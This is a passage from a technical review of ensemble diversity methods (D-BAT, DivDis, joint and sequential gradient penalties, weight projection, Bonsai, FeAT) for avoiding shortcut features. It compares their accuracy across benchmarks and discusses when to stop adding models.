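| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% (ordinary training 27.1%) |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | Not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% (ordinary training 51.7%) |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

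The table gives a separate baseline for the second set-up in some cases. For the coloured digits, this set-up used only five of the ten classes, so a random guess is more likely to be right.

The three artificial datasets give the clearest evidence, because a model that follows the shortcut scores at chance on them. On MNIST-CIFAR, the second D-BAT model did about as well with the photographs as the late models in Yunis's projection experiments, which needed dozens of rounds. However, D-BAT was helped by images in which the digit and the photograph indicate different classes, which the projection method didn't have.

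When the unlabelled photographs showed neither cars nor trucks, accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR fell to 58.0%. The network may have learned to recognize the unfamiliar photographs and reverse its answer on them, which is the failure described above. On the coloured digits and the clothing, unlabelled images of other categories worked almost as well as test data.

The gain on Camelyon17 is large but harder to attribute to disagreement. The best α was 0.000001, the smallest value tried. The slope of the penalty with respect to model 2's log-odds never exceeds 1 in size, so the gradient from an unlabelled image is at most a millionth of that from a badly misclassified labelled one. Running the new hospital's images through the network during training may itself have helped, for instance by updating the averages that batch normalization keeps. A run with those images and α set to zero would separate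 the two effects. The reported spread between the three runs of ordinary training was 0.4 points, compared with 6 to 9 points in the papers on Bonsai and FeAT, so it may understate the uncertainty.

Pagliardini and colleagues also measured confidence on unfamiliar images. They trained ensembles of four networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data, and tested the ensembles on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Most of D-BAT's predicted probabilities were below 0.7, whereas ordinary ensembles often gave probabilities above 0.9. D-BAT was slightly less accurate on the five labelled classes (91.2% against 92%).

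Yunis groups D-BAT with *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), whose DivDis method trains its models together, and with a 2025 method by To and colleagues. Yunis objects that such methods need information about a particular test distribution, which may not be known in advance. This objection applies only partly to D-BAT, because its results with other unlabelled data show that it can do without samples from the test distribution. However, someone still has to find unlabelled data that separate the features.

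### How often the shortcut is right in the unlabelled data

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later varied the unlabelled data directly in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They describe an unlabelled set by its *spurious ratio* *r*, the share of inputs on which the shortcut gives the correct label. At *r* = 0 the shortcut is always wrong, at *r* = 0.5 it carries no information in a two-class problem, and at *r* = 1 it is always right, as in the training data.

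D-BAT has been compared with a version of DivDis that trains models in sequence. DivDis rewards the new model for predictions that are statistically independent of the old model's, so the two models should agree on about half of a balanced set. D-BAT instead rewards disagreement on every input.

In a two-dimensional problem with straight boundaries, Benoit and colleagues proved that D-BAT finds the true rule at *r* = 0 and the reverse of the shortcut at *r* = 0.5. Sequential DivDis finds the true rule at *r* = 0.5 and a diagonal boundary at *r* = 0. Pagliardini and colleagues had argued that independence is the wrong goal, because two models that always give opposite answers are completely dependent. Their demonstration used only inputs on which the shortcut was wrong (*r* = 0), which favours D-BAT.

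Experiments on MNIST-CIFAR with a small convolutional network gave the same ranking. Each method was most accurate at its own ratio and lost up to 30 points of accuracy at other ratios. Both approached chance as *r* approached 1. Choosing the best α for each ratio did not change the pattern.

The proof assumes that models give only probabilities of 0 or 1, so a single unlabelled input on which model 2 agrees with model 1 makes the penalty infinite. Real models give less extreme probabilities, and Pagliardini and colleagues got their 73.3% on MNIST-CIFAR with balanced unlabelled data, where the proof predicts a reversed shortcut. They used an α of at most 1, while Benoit and colleagues used 5 in their main experiments. In the calculation with four combinations above, an α of 5 reverses the rule and an α of 1 does not. The difference in α can't be the whole explanation, though, because Benoit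 and colleagues found that a larger α generally improved accuracy.

The effect was also much smaller on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognize hair colour and gender was the shortcut. D-BAT scored 84.6% at *r* = 0 and 82.8% at *r* = 0.5, while sequential DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%. Choosing the worse of these two ratios therefore lowered each method's accuracy by less than two points. Accuracy dropped sharply only at *r* = 1, where the unlabelled data had the same correlation as the training data. D-BAT scored 74.6% there and DivDis 73.2%.

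### Why disagreement alone doesn't find the right feature

Models can disagree as much as the penalty requires and still all be wrong. Suppose four unlabelled images have the true labels 0000. The labellings 1111, 0101, 1010, 0011, 1100, 0110 and 1001 each get at most two images right, and any two of them agree on at most two. Seven models could therefore fit the training data perfectly, produce these labellings, and do no better than chance on these images. Benoit and colleagues generalise this to 2*N* − 1 labellings of *N* images, using a code that exists when, for example, *N* is a power of two.

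In practice, the second model's answers are far from arbitrary, because the network still favours functions it can learn easily. Benoit and colleagues checked this by training two networks from different random starts on the labels that a D-BAT model produced. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the two networks agreed on 82% of new images, compared with 83% when trained on the true labels and 63% when trained on random labels. The D-BAT model itself was right on only 60.1% of the test images, so it had learned something regular, but mostly not the intended feature.

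The choice of starting network therefore matters a lot. The table compares starting networks on Office-Home and on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training image. The Waterbirds figures are accuracy on the worst group. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and ViT is a transformer network for images.

| Starting network | Waterbirds, model 1 | Waterbirds, model 2 | Office-Home, model 1 | Office-Home, model 2 |
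|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random weights | 8.6% | 15.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| ViT, trained on ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT, trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet images | 11.9% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 61.9% |

On Waterbirds, disagreement made a large difference, but only with some starting networks. Of the ten that Benoit and colleagues tried, only the three pretrained ones in the table gave a second model that beat the 50% expected from guessing. On Office-Home, most of the variation came from the starting network, and the second model was rarely much better than the first. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which networks would do well.

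Benoit and colleagues also showed that the best network can depend on the unlabelled data. They split the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and built two shortcuts, one that a fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. Both shortcuts gave the correct label on all of roughly 12,000 training images. They then ran D-BAT on two unlabelled sets of about 24,000 images.

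| Unlabelled data | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network's shortcut always wrong, ResNet's shortcut right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's shortcut always wrong, fully connected network's shortcut right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The training data were the same in both rows. Each network did well only when its own shortcut was always wrong in the unlabelled data, which is D-BAT's best case. Benoit and colleagues built the unlabelled sets knowing each network's preferences, so the experiment shows that such reversals are possible but not how common they are.

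### More than two models

Training more models did not make up for a poor starting network. Benoit and colleagues ran D-BAT up to a fifth model, using the second-best starting network for each dataset. On Waterbirds, the second model scored 57.1% on the worst group, and the next three scored 45.0%, 45.5% and 44.5%. On Office-Home, models two to five scored between 60.8% and 62.6%.

The form of the penalty may explain part of the Waterbirds result. With only two classes, a third model can't disagree with both predecessors on an input where they disagree with each other. If both predecessors are certain, the penalty on that input is proportional to −log *q* − log(1 − *q*), where *q* is the third model's probability for either class. This is smallest at *q* = 0.5, so the penalty pushes the third model towards indecision instead of towards a new feature. Office-Home has 65 classes, so a third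 model can disagree with both predecessors, and its flat results must have another cause.

Pagliardini and colleagues did see benefits from larger sets on Waterbirds and Office-Home, where ensembles of up to five D-BAT models beat ordinary ensembles of the same size. They measured the accuracy of the combined predictions, which can improve even when no later model is better than the second.

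## Whether sequential training finds more distinct features than joint or independent training

Every blocking rule described so far applies to one new model at a time while the earlier models stay fixed. The two obvious alternatives are *joint training*, which trains all the models at once with a penalty on their similarity, and an *independent ensemble*, whose models train separately from different random starts with no such penalty. Training in sequence is worth the extra time only if it finds features that these two miss. Direct comparisons are rare, and the one most relevant to gradient penalties favoured joint training.

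### Penalizing similar gradients in all models at once

Find-another-explanation fails when the first model already uses every feature. To avoid this, Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez proposed in 2018 to train the models together. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, developed the idea into a method called local independence training. For a two-class problem and a set of models *f*ₘ that output log-odds, the loss is

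*L* = Σₘ E[−log *p*(*y* | *f*ₘ(*x*))] + λ Σₗ≠ₘ E[cos²(∇*f*ₗ(*x*), ∇*f*ₘ(*x*))]

where E is the average over the training examples, ∇*f* is the input gradient and cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. The first sum is the ordinary cross-entropy, which each model pays separately. The second sum compares the models in pairs. The squared cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same or opposite directions and 0 if they are at right angles.

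Right angles matter because of what happens when the input changes slightly. The output of a model *g* rises fastest along its own gradient. If the input moves a small distance ε that way, another model *f* changes by

*f*(*x* + ε∇*g*) − *f*(*x*) ≈ ε ∇*f* · ∇*g*

If the two gradients are at right angles, their dot product is zero, so a small step along the gradient of *g* raises the output of *g* and leaves the output of *f* almost unchanged. The two models can agree on every training label and still make different predictions away from the training data. Penalizing similar predictions, by contrast, conflicts with accuracy on the training examples.

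In joint training none of the models is fixed, so two models that both begin with a mixture of two features can each move towards a different one. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez tested this on three two-dimensional datasets where two different rules give the same training labels. In one dataset each rule used a single coordinate, but in the other two both rules used both coordinates, so selecting input columns could not have separated them. A pair of jointly trained networks recovered the two rules fairly well on all three datasets, while an ordinary network learned a blend. On the eight-coordinate data with four rules, four jointly trained networks each came close to one rule.

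These datasets suited the method because every rule was perfectly accurate and the researchers knew how many there were. The 2019 paper used five standard tables of real data, where the number of rules and their accuracy were unknown. Ross and colleagues trained on the half of the examples closest to the average and tested on the outlying half. They also ran an independent ensemble, AdaBoost (a standard form of boosting) and negative correlation learning, which trains models jointly and penalizes similar errors on the training set. The scores are areas under the curve.

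| Dataset | Independent ensemble | AdaBoost | Joint, similar errors penalized | Joint, similar gradients penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The gradient penalty helped clearly on two datasets and changed results by at most 0.01 on the others. When training and test examples came from the same random split, it gained at most 0.03 over the independent ensemble. Ross and colleagues chose the ensemble size and λ using validation examples from the outlying half, so the gains depend on some access to unusual data.

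AdaBoost is the only sequential method in the table, and it matched the independent ensemble on every dataset. Ross and colleagues report no diversity scores for it on four of the five datasets, probably because the first network made no training errors and boosting stopped. The comparison is therefore evidence against error-based sequences on easy data, but it doesn't show how a sequence with gradient masks or projections would have done.

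A further test used hospital records to predict which intensive-care patients would die. Two clinicians found the explanations from ordinary networks somewhat confusing, because several measurements carry nearly the same information. The jointly trained models each made more sense on their own. The differences between them pointed to an overlap between two blood measurements, urea nitrogen and creatinine, which an ordinary network had blended.

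### Joint training on four-part images

Teney and colleagues applied a similar penalty to images and to much larger sets of models. Each model *g*ᵢ reads a representation *h* of the image, and the loss is

Σᵢ (classification loss of *g*ᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇*g*ᵢ(*h*ₖ) · ∇*g*ⱼ(*h*ₖ)

where *k* runs over the training examples and the gradient is that of the model's highest class score. This penalty is a plain dot product, so it also falls when the gradients shrink or point in opposite directions.

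Teney and colleagues' main test used collages of four image blocks, one each from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). In training, every block predicts the label perfectly, but in each of the four test sets only one block still does. For each set of models, the table gives the accuracy of the best one on each test set. The top row shows how well the small network can do with each block when it is trained on data in which only that block is informative.

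| Set of models | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one informative block in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 independent models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 joint models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 joint models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 joint models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

In all five repetitions, the 32 joint models together used all four blocks, and each model was usually good on only one test set. The 32 independent models stayed at chance on three blocks, so picking the best of many models does not by itself explain the joint models' results. More of the joint models relied on the digits and the clothing than on the harder blocks, which may be why larger sets of models did better on the photographs.

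The gains on natural images were smaller. One dataset contains photographs of six activities whose usual setting changes between training and test, for example from climbing on rock to climbing on ice. With 64 models, the diversity penalty raised the average model's accuracy from 62.0% to 64.4% and the best model's from 64.9% to 67.1%. But a penalty on the size of each model's outputs, which doesn't compare models, gave 64.3% and 67.0%, so the diversity penalty added almost nothing to the best model.

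The other dataset, PACS, shows seven kinds of object in four visual styles. Teney and colleagues trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Averaged over the four possible test styles, the best of 64 models improved from 82.9% to 84.2%. They then used the best model for paintings to detect horses and people in a separate collection of photographs. Its area under the curve was 0.80, against 0.75 for the best independent model, and penalizing gradient size did not reach 0.80. Teney and colleagues set the penalty strength and picked the best model using test data, so all these figures are what a perfect selection method would achieve.

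### Three features that each match the label 80% of the time

The case for joint training is easiest to see when several features are equally easy and none is perfect. Suppose that three features each take the value +1 or −1, and that each matches the label in 80% of examples, independently of the others. Ordinary training of a linear model gives them equal weights, so the model follows the majority. It is right whenever at least two features match, which happens in

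0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 89.6%

of examples. Its input gradient has three equal entries. All three pass the cutoff, the mask covers every feature, and the second model is left guessing at 50%.

Projecting out the direction (1, 1, 1) does no better, because the weights of any later linear model must then sum to zero. Losses on the other features therefore cancel any average gain from one feature.

Jointly trained models can each use a different feature. Their gradients are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the penalty is zero, and each model is right 80% of the time. A majority vote among the three is right 89.6% of the time, the same as the majority-vote model. Having separate models helps when some features become unreliable. If the second and third features become coin flips in new data, the majority-vote model falls to 65%, while the model that uses the first feature stays at 80%.

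This outcome isn't guaranteed. The best linear model on all three features has a cross-entropy of about 0.28, compared with 0.50 for a model that uses one feature, so splitting the features raises each model's cross-entropy by about 0.22. If all three models use the majority vote instead, each of the three pairs adds λ to the loss. Counting each pair once, the split has a lower total loss only when λ is above about 0.22. Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez used 0.1 throughout, which was enough because every rule in their data was perfect, so a model could give up a second rule without increasing its loss.

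Requiring the models' weights to be at right angles also doesn't force each model to use a single feature. The weights (2, 2, −1), (2, −1, 2) and (−1, 2, 2) are at right angles too. A model with any of these weights is right only 70% of the time, but with the best scaling its cross-entropy is about 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 of a single-feature model. Minimizing the loss therefore slightly favors a set in which every model mixes all three features. Teney and colleagues concede that nothing guarantees each model will correspond to a meaningful feature.

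| Procedure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, with masks or projection | 89.6% | 50% | 50% |
| Jointly, one feature each | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Jointly, mixed weights at right angles | 70.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% |

Masks have a related weakness when two good explanations share a feature. Suppose a model needs *A* and *B* together to predict the label, and *C* is a copy of *B*. Then {*A*, *B*} and {*A*, *C*} are equally good, and each is a Markov boundary, meaning a smallest set of variables sufficient for the prediction. If the first model uses *A* and *B*, the mask leaves only *C*, which is not enough, so the loop never finds {*A*, *C*}. Under the joint penalty, the two models' gradients, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), have a squared cosine of 0.25, so the penalty discourages learning both pairs but doesn't rule it out.

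Sequential training also has advantages over joint training. Each new model trains against a fixed penalty because the earlier models no longer change, whereas in joint training the penalty on each model changes as the others train. Sequential training can also continue until it stops finding new features, while joint training requires choosing the number of models in advance. Teney and colleagues point out that with too few models, one may combine a reliable feature with a misleading one, and with too many, several may each learn a fragment of the reliable one.

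### Attempts to train the same penalty in both orders

Teney and colleagues tried both sequential and joint training with the same kind of penalty. They began with the sequential version and wrote the joint one as a baseline. To their surprise, the baseline worked better, and despite much effort they could not get the sequential version to match it.

On the collages, each new model in the sequence switched to another pixel of the digit and never to a different part of the image, even after a very large number of models. This happened whether the penalty covered only the last two models or all the models so far. Teney and colleagues also report that the researchers behind find-another-explanation told them privately that "sequential training doesn't work in most cases".

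This is the closest comparison available because the task and the penalty were the same in both orders, but Teney and colleagues describe it in only a few sentences and give no accuracy figures for the sequence. Their explanation is that a new model needs only a marginal change to differ from its predecessors, whereas joint training constrains all the models against each other at once. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Joint training doesn't always avoid the problem either. The networks that Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez trained together on images sometimes satisfied the penalty by using alternate pixels.

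Yunis's projection experiments support this account only in part. His networks also moved slowly through ever finer details of the digit, but after dozens of rounds they began to use the photograph, probably because his projection permanently removes whatever the earlier models used, while a dot-product penalty only discourages similarity. A sequence can therefore move past an easy feature if the constraint is strict enough and the user can run many rounds. His results and those on the collages come from different images and networks, so comparing their accuracies can't show which order is better.

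Yunis dismisses the joint method, saying it fails without a pretrained network. That doesn't fit the collage experiments, in which the models read the raw pixels without a pretrained network. He did not run a joint version himself.

It's also unclear whether sequential training finds more distinct features in methods that use unlabelled data. DivDis originally trained its models jointly, but Benoit and colleagues compared D-BAT only with the sequential version of DivDis, so their results don't show how sequential training compares with joint training.

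### Learner collusion

Yunis's general reason for avoiding joint training is that it can collapse to poor solutions. He takes this from *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Liu and colleagues, 2023). That paper uses "joint training" more narrowly than this section does, to mean minimizing the loss of the ensemble's combined prediction.

An independent ensemble of *M* models minimizes the average of their separate losses, (1/*M*) Σⱼ *L*(*f*ⱼ, *y*), where *f*ⱼ is the prediction of model *j*. Joint training in the narrow sense minimizes *L*(*f̄*, *y*), the loss of their average prediction *f̄*. Jeffares and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet with eight types of network and three to ten models per ensemble. Independent training was more accurate every time, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points, even though the joint loss seems the better target because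 users of an ensemble care about its combined prediction. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% when trained independently and 62.7% when trained on their combined loss.

They define the ensemble's diversity as the gap between the two targets:

diversity = (1/*M*) Σⱼ *L*(*f*ⱼ, *y*) − *L*(*f̄*, *y*)

For squared error, diversity equals the variance of the models' predictions around their average. The combined loss equals the average of the separate losses minus the diversity, so training can lower it by making the models differ. The easiest way is for some models to shift their predictions in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel.

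Suppose the correct value is 1 and two models both predict 0.8. The average of their separate losses and their combined loss are both 0.04, and their diversity is zero. If one model moves to 1.8 and the other to −0.2, the average prediction is still 0.8, so the combined loss is still 0.04. The average separate loss rises to 1.04 and the diversity to 1, although neither model has learned anything new. Jeffares and colleagues call this *learner collusion*. They found that the apparent diversity doesn't carry over to new data, which widens the gap between training and test performance.

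The result doesn't transfer directly to the gradient penalties. Both losses above include each model's own classification loss, which would average 1.04 for each of the two shifted models instead of 0.04. The shift also wouldn't lower the penalty, because adding a constant to a model's output leaves its gradient unchanged. Jeffares and colleagues put methods with separate losses and a diversity term in another category, which their ImageNet comparison doesn't cover. The result is relevant to negative correlation learning as Yunis writes it, since that version scores the combined prediction.

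A gradient penalty, however, allows another kind of collusion. Let *x* be an easy feature and *z* an input that never varies in the training data, such as a pixel that is always blank. The models *x* + *z* and *x* − *z* have perpendicular gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the squared-cosine penalty is zero. Yet both models depend entirely on *x*, and their accuracy is unaffected. The incentive is stronger with the plain dot product, because the penalty for *x* + *bz* and *x* − *bz* is 1 − *b*², which keeps falling as *b* grows. The very large gradients that Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez saw on unchanging pixels are an example of this.

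Such cancellation is harder in sequential training. The first model trains without a penalty, so nothing pushes it to put weight on *z*. If its weight there is 0.01, the second model needs a weight of −100 to cancel the similarity on *x*, and weight decay discourages weights that large. In joint training, both models can grow their weights on *z* together, and weights of size 1 are enough. The original gradient mask prevents this cancellation because it penalizes each masked entry separately, so a large gradient elsewhere can't offset it. There is therefore some reason to prefer fixed predecessors, even though the evidence Yunis cites concerns a different loss.

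### Independent ensembles on natural data

Independent ensembles failed on MNIST-CIFAR and the collages because the digit was so much easier to learn than the other features that the random initialization made no difference. Natural images seem to have many features of similar difficulty, so the random initialization can determine which ones a network learns.

Zhang and Bottou found in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* that joining the features of separately trained networks helps most when the task changes. According to Yunis, one large network with the same total number of parameters does about as well on data like the training data but much worse on a related task, so size alone doesn't explain the benefit. He adds that Yang and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion when they matched the computation. The independent ensemble is therefore a strong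 baseline for any method claimed to find more features.

Yunis tested his sequential methods against that baseline. He trained ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet images, joined the features of ten networks, and trained a linear probe on them to recognize the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The comparison also included one network four times as wide.

| Networks | Accuracy of the probe on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
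| One network, four times as wide | 25.1 ± 0.6% |
| Ten independent networks | 29.8 ± 0.4% |
| Ten in sequence, weight projection | 30.4 ± 0.3% |
| Ten in sequence, penalty on similar representations (CKA) | 35.7 ± 0.3% |

The ensembles are comparable because they have the same number of networks of the same design. The CKA penalty gained 5.9 points, far more than the variation between repetitions. Yunis tried many settings of this penalty and reports the best, and an independent ensemble has no such settings to tune. That advantage is unlikely to explain such a large gap. This result is the strongest evidence on natural images that sequential training can find more distinct features than independent training.

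The projection gained only 0.6 points. The networks in its sequence all started from the same weights, whereas the independent networks started from different ones. The projection therefore seems to have replaced the variety that comes from different initial weights and added little to it. Nobody has reported a run that combines the projection with different initial weights.

The wide network is less comparable. It did worst despite having 181 million parameters, against about 110 million for ten standard networks. But if the probe read the last hidden layer, it received about 5,000 numbers per image from the ten networks and about 2,000 from the wide one, which may explain part of the difference.

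The CKA gain might also be smaller in full-scale training. To save time, Yunis used only 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A network that has to separate only ten classes can leave many features unused, so a diversity penalty has many to push it toward. Training on all 1,000 classes might leave less capacity for alternative solutions, as Yunis suspects is the case with text.

In the text experiments, Yunis trained sets of six language models on simple children's stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The cross-entropy (lower is better) was 7.68 ± 0.02 for independent models and 7.69 ± 0.03 for the sequence with the CKA penalty. Four other ways of computing the penalty, such as comparing single tokens (word fragments) instead of whole sequences, gave cross-entropies between 7.69 and 7.72.

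The test may be too hard to show a difference. A cross-entropy of 7.68 means the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 2,000, so none of them predicted the new text well. Yunis did find that the six small models together beat one model three times as wide, which agrees with the image results on independent ensembles. As with the images, he trained no set of models jointly, so his experiments compare sequential training with independent training but not with joint training.

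### Time and memory

The three approaches use hardware differently, which may decide the choice in practice.

| | Independent | Joint | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks in memory | One per machine | All of them | The new one, plus any earlier ones the penalty needs |
| Time with many machines | One training run | One slower run | One run per round |
| Number of models | Can grow later | Fixed in advance | Can grow later |

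The gradient penalties require second derivatives because training differentiates a loss that already contains a gradient. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* reports that this takes about 1.5 times as long as training an independent ensemble and uses more memory. However, a small set of models can be enough. In the intensive-care test, two strongly separated models improved the predictions about as much as 13 weakly separated ones. On the full dataset, the ensemble size selected by validation was three models for the joint method and 13 for the independent ensemble, so the joint method can require less computation overall.

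The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 28 for 8 models to 4,560 for 96. Teney and colleagues limited the computation by using small classifiers and giving them all the same batches of examples. This let them train 96 models at once on a laptop for the collages, where each classifier read the raw pixels. On natural images, the classifiers shared one pretrained network that extracted features. Teney and colleagues lacked the computing power to try the method on complete networks of ResNet size, so the results on natural images concern different uses of the same extracted features. None of the classifiers can use a feature that the shared network never learned.

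Yunis trained complete networks from scratch, which is harder but matters if the missing features aren't in any existing representation. A joint version of his CKA penalty would have to keep all ten networks and their internal outputs in memory. His sequential version keeps only two, because each step compares the new network with one randomly chosen predecessor. The predecessor processes the batch but isn't trained, so a step takes less than twice the compute of an ordinary one. The weight projection uses even less memory, since it stores only a list of directions for each layer. But the ten networks have to be trained one after another, while an independent ensemble can be trained on ten machines in the time of a single run.

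## When to stop adding models

Adding models could go on for a very long time, because a large network usually fits its training data even when no useful features are left to learn. Each method therefore needs a stopping rule.

| Method | The loop stops when |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing |
| Bonsai | it has run a number of rounds fixed in advance |
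| FeAT | training accuracy falls below a threshold or the old heads stop working |
| Iterative nullspace projection | a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common class |
| Weight projection (Yunis) | it has run 50 rounds or no unblocked directions are left |

A rule that stops when a new model fails can stop too early, because blocking the features that earlier models used can make training hard even when other predictive features remain. It can also stop too late, because new models may keep succeeding on weak or meaningless patterns, or on further fragments of a feature that earlier models already found.

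### Falling accuracy and unchanged explanations

Ross and colleagues stop adding models in find-another-explanation when accuracy drops, when the explanations stop changing, or when the explanations change only after a large increase in the penalty strength λ₁. They argue that the loop has then covered the space of possible models, and they treat the number of models as a rough measure of the dataset's redundancy.

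A fall in training accuracy can be a sign that a later model has stopped using a misleading feature. One network reached 98% training accuracy on plain MNIST digits and 99.6% on Decoy MNIST, where a grey square reveals the digit. A second model that ignores the square should therefore lose one or two points. On Iris-Cancer, the later models fit the training data worse than the first but did better on the test data. In ColoredMNIST, a model that uses shape scores about ten points lower in training than one that uses colour. Stopping at the first decline would discard the better model in cases like these.

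The explanations didn't give a clear signal either. They changed from round to round on 20 Newsgroups and were still changing in the last round on Decoy MNIST.

The toy images with two rules gave the clearest sign of when to stop, because the third model guessed at random. But the third round also used a much stronger penalty, which may have caused this by itself. A control run could apply the same penalty to the corner pixels alone. If the network still learned the top-middle rule, the penalty's strength would not explain the third model's failure.

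The number of models depends as much on the settings as on the data. With the usual cutoff, each MNIST mask marks 16 to 39 of the 784 pixels. If every round marked only new pixels, the masks would cover the image in about 20 to 49 rounds. Ross and colleagues found that the number of marked entries falls roughly exponentially as the cutoff rises, so a modest change in the cutoff could make a dataset appear much more or less redundant.

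### Bonsai's third round

Bonsai avoids the problem of detecting the end by having the user choose the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds on Camelyon17 and tested each round's model separately at the new hospital, with five runs per round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 66.6 ± 9.8% | 73.2 ± 5.7% | 61.8 ± 10.2% |

Merging the third model's features with those of the other two made the result worse, even though the third model's accuracy was still well above the 50% expected by chance. A rule that stops only when accuracy falls to chance would have kept this model and trained a fourth. The next table compares merges of two and three rounds, with the merged features frozen and only a final layer trained on them. The settings were chosen on held-out images from the training hospitals.

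| Final training method | Two rounds merged | Three rounds merged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.2 ± 2.6% | 72.9 ± 5.3% |
| IRMv1 | 78.0 ± 2.1% | 72.7 ± 5.5% |
| vREx | 77.9 ± 2.7% | 72.7 ± 5.4% |
| CLOvE | 77.8 ± 2.2% | 72.8 ± 5.4% |

Accuracy fell by about five points with every method, and by 3.6 to 5.4 points when Zhang and colleagues chose the settings on images from the fifth hospital instead. These comparisons are not independent, because all four methods use the same merged features. For ordinary training, the 5.3-point drop is about twice its standard error, so the loss is likely but not certain.

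Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. The features from the third round predict less well, and the merged network has to fit more features, including poor ones, into a representation of the same size. The second reason implies that an extra round can do harm even if the features from the first two rounds were good. A user can guard against this by merging after each round and comparing the merged networks on validation data. This requires an additional training run per round, which Bonsai's worst-group training was meant to avoid.

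The best number of rounds probably differs between datasets, and a number fixed in advance doesn't account for this. Chen and colleagues make a similar criticism. Bonsai finds features and merges them in separate steps, so it has no intermediate network that could be used to check whether another round helped.

### FeAT and the return to colour

FeAT keeps one feature extractor throughout, so the extractor can be checked after every round. In the general version, Chen and colleagues stop when the new head's training accuracy falls below a threshold. In the lightweight version, which they used in their experiments, they also measure *retention accuracy*, the accuracy on the examples that the previous round's model got right. Low retention accuracy means learning the new feature has damaged the old one. They stop when the two accuracies add up to less than 130%, which represents 80% training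 accuracy plus 50% retention accuracy.

The table shows the results of each round on ColoredMNIST and on the reversed version, in which shape matches the label on 90% of training images and colour matches it on 75% or 80%.

| Dataset | Round | Training accuracy | Retention accuracy | Sum | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 1 | 85.1% | | | 11.1% |
| | 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 160% | 70.6% |
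| | 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 129% | 10.1% |
| Reversed | 1 | 88.6% | | | 73.5% |
| | 2 | 74.3% | 85.9% | 160% | 17.3% |
| | 3 | 86.1% | 48.1% | 134% | 85.4% |
| | 4 | 77.3% | 29.1% | 106% | 12.5% |

On ColoredMNIST, a training accuracy threshold alone could not have kept the useful second model and rejected the third. The second model reached 71.9% and the third 84.9%, so any threshold high enough to reject the third would also have rejected the second. The third model did well in training because it had gone back to using colour, as its test accuracy of 10.1% shows.

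Retention accuracy only narrowly detected the problem. The third round on ColoredMNIST, which destroyed the useful feature, missed the 130% limit by 1.25 points, about as much as its training accuracy varied between runs. The third round on the reversed dataset, which recovered the useful feature, passed by four points. The two rounds look almost the same on both measures that the rule uses.

The network seems to have alternated between the two features. On ColoredMNIST it used colour, then shape, then colour. On the reversed dataset it relied mostly on shape, then colour, then shape, then colour. The 130% limit stopped each sequence just after a round that relied on shape. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the limit only on these two datasets, so it may not carry over to tasks with more classes or less label noise, where typical accuracies differ.

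The alternation probably comes from the lightweight version, which discards the older groups of examples. The full version would keep the images on which colour failed in round 1 and those on which shape failed in round 2, along with the whole training set. If colour and shape are the only cues and err independently, no rule built from them exceeds 50% accuracy on all three sets at once, as with Bonsai's four groups. A third head would then maximise its accuracy on its worst set by guessing, so a threshold between 50% and 72% would stop the loop. Training accuracy is a reasonable signal only if the method keeps the groups from every earlier round. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training accuracy may not suit the lightweight version, and suggest checking retention or accuracy on validation data from another source.

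A failed round can also damage the earlier models, because all the heads share one extractor. Going back to the previous round requires a copy of the extractor saved before the failed round. With Bonsai, the user can instead leave the last model out of the merge.

### Chance accuracy and exhausted directions

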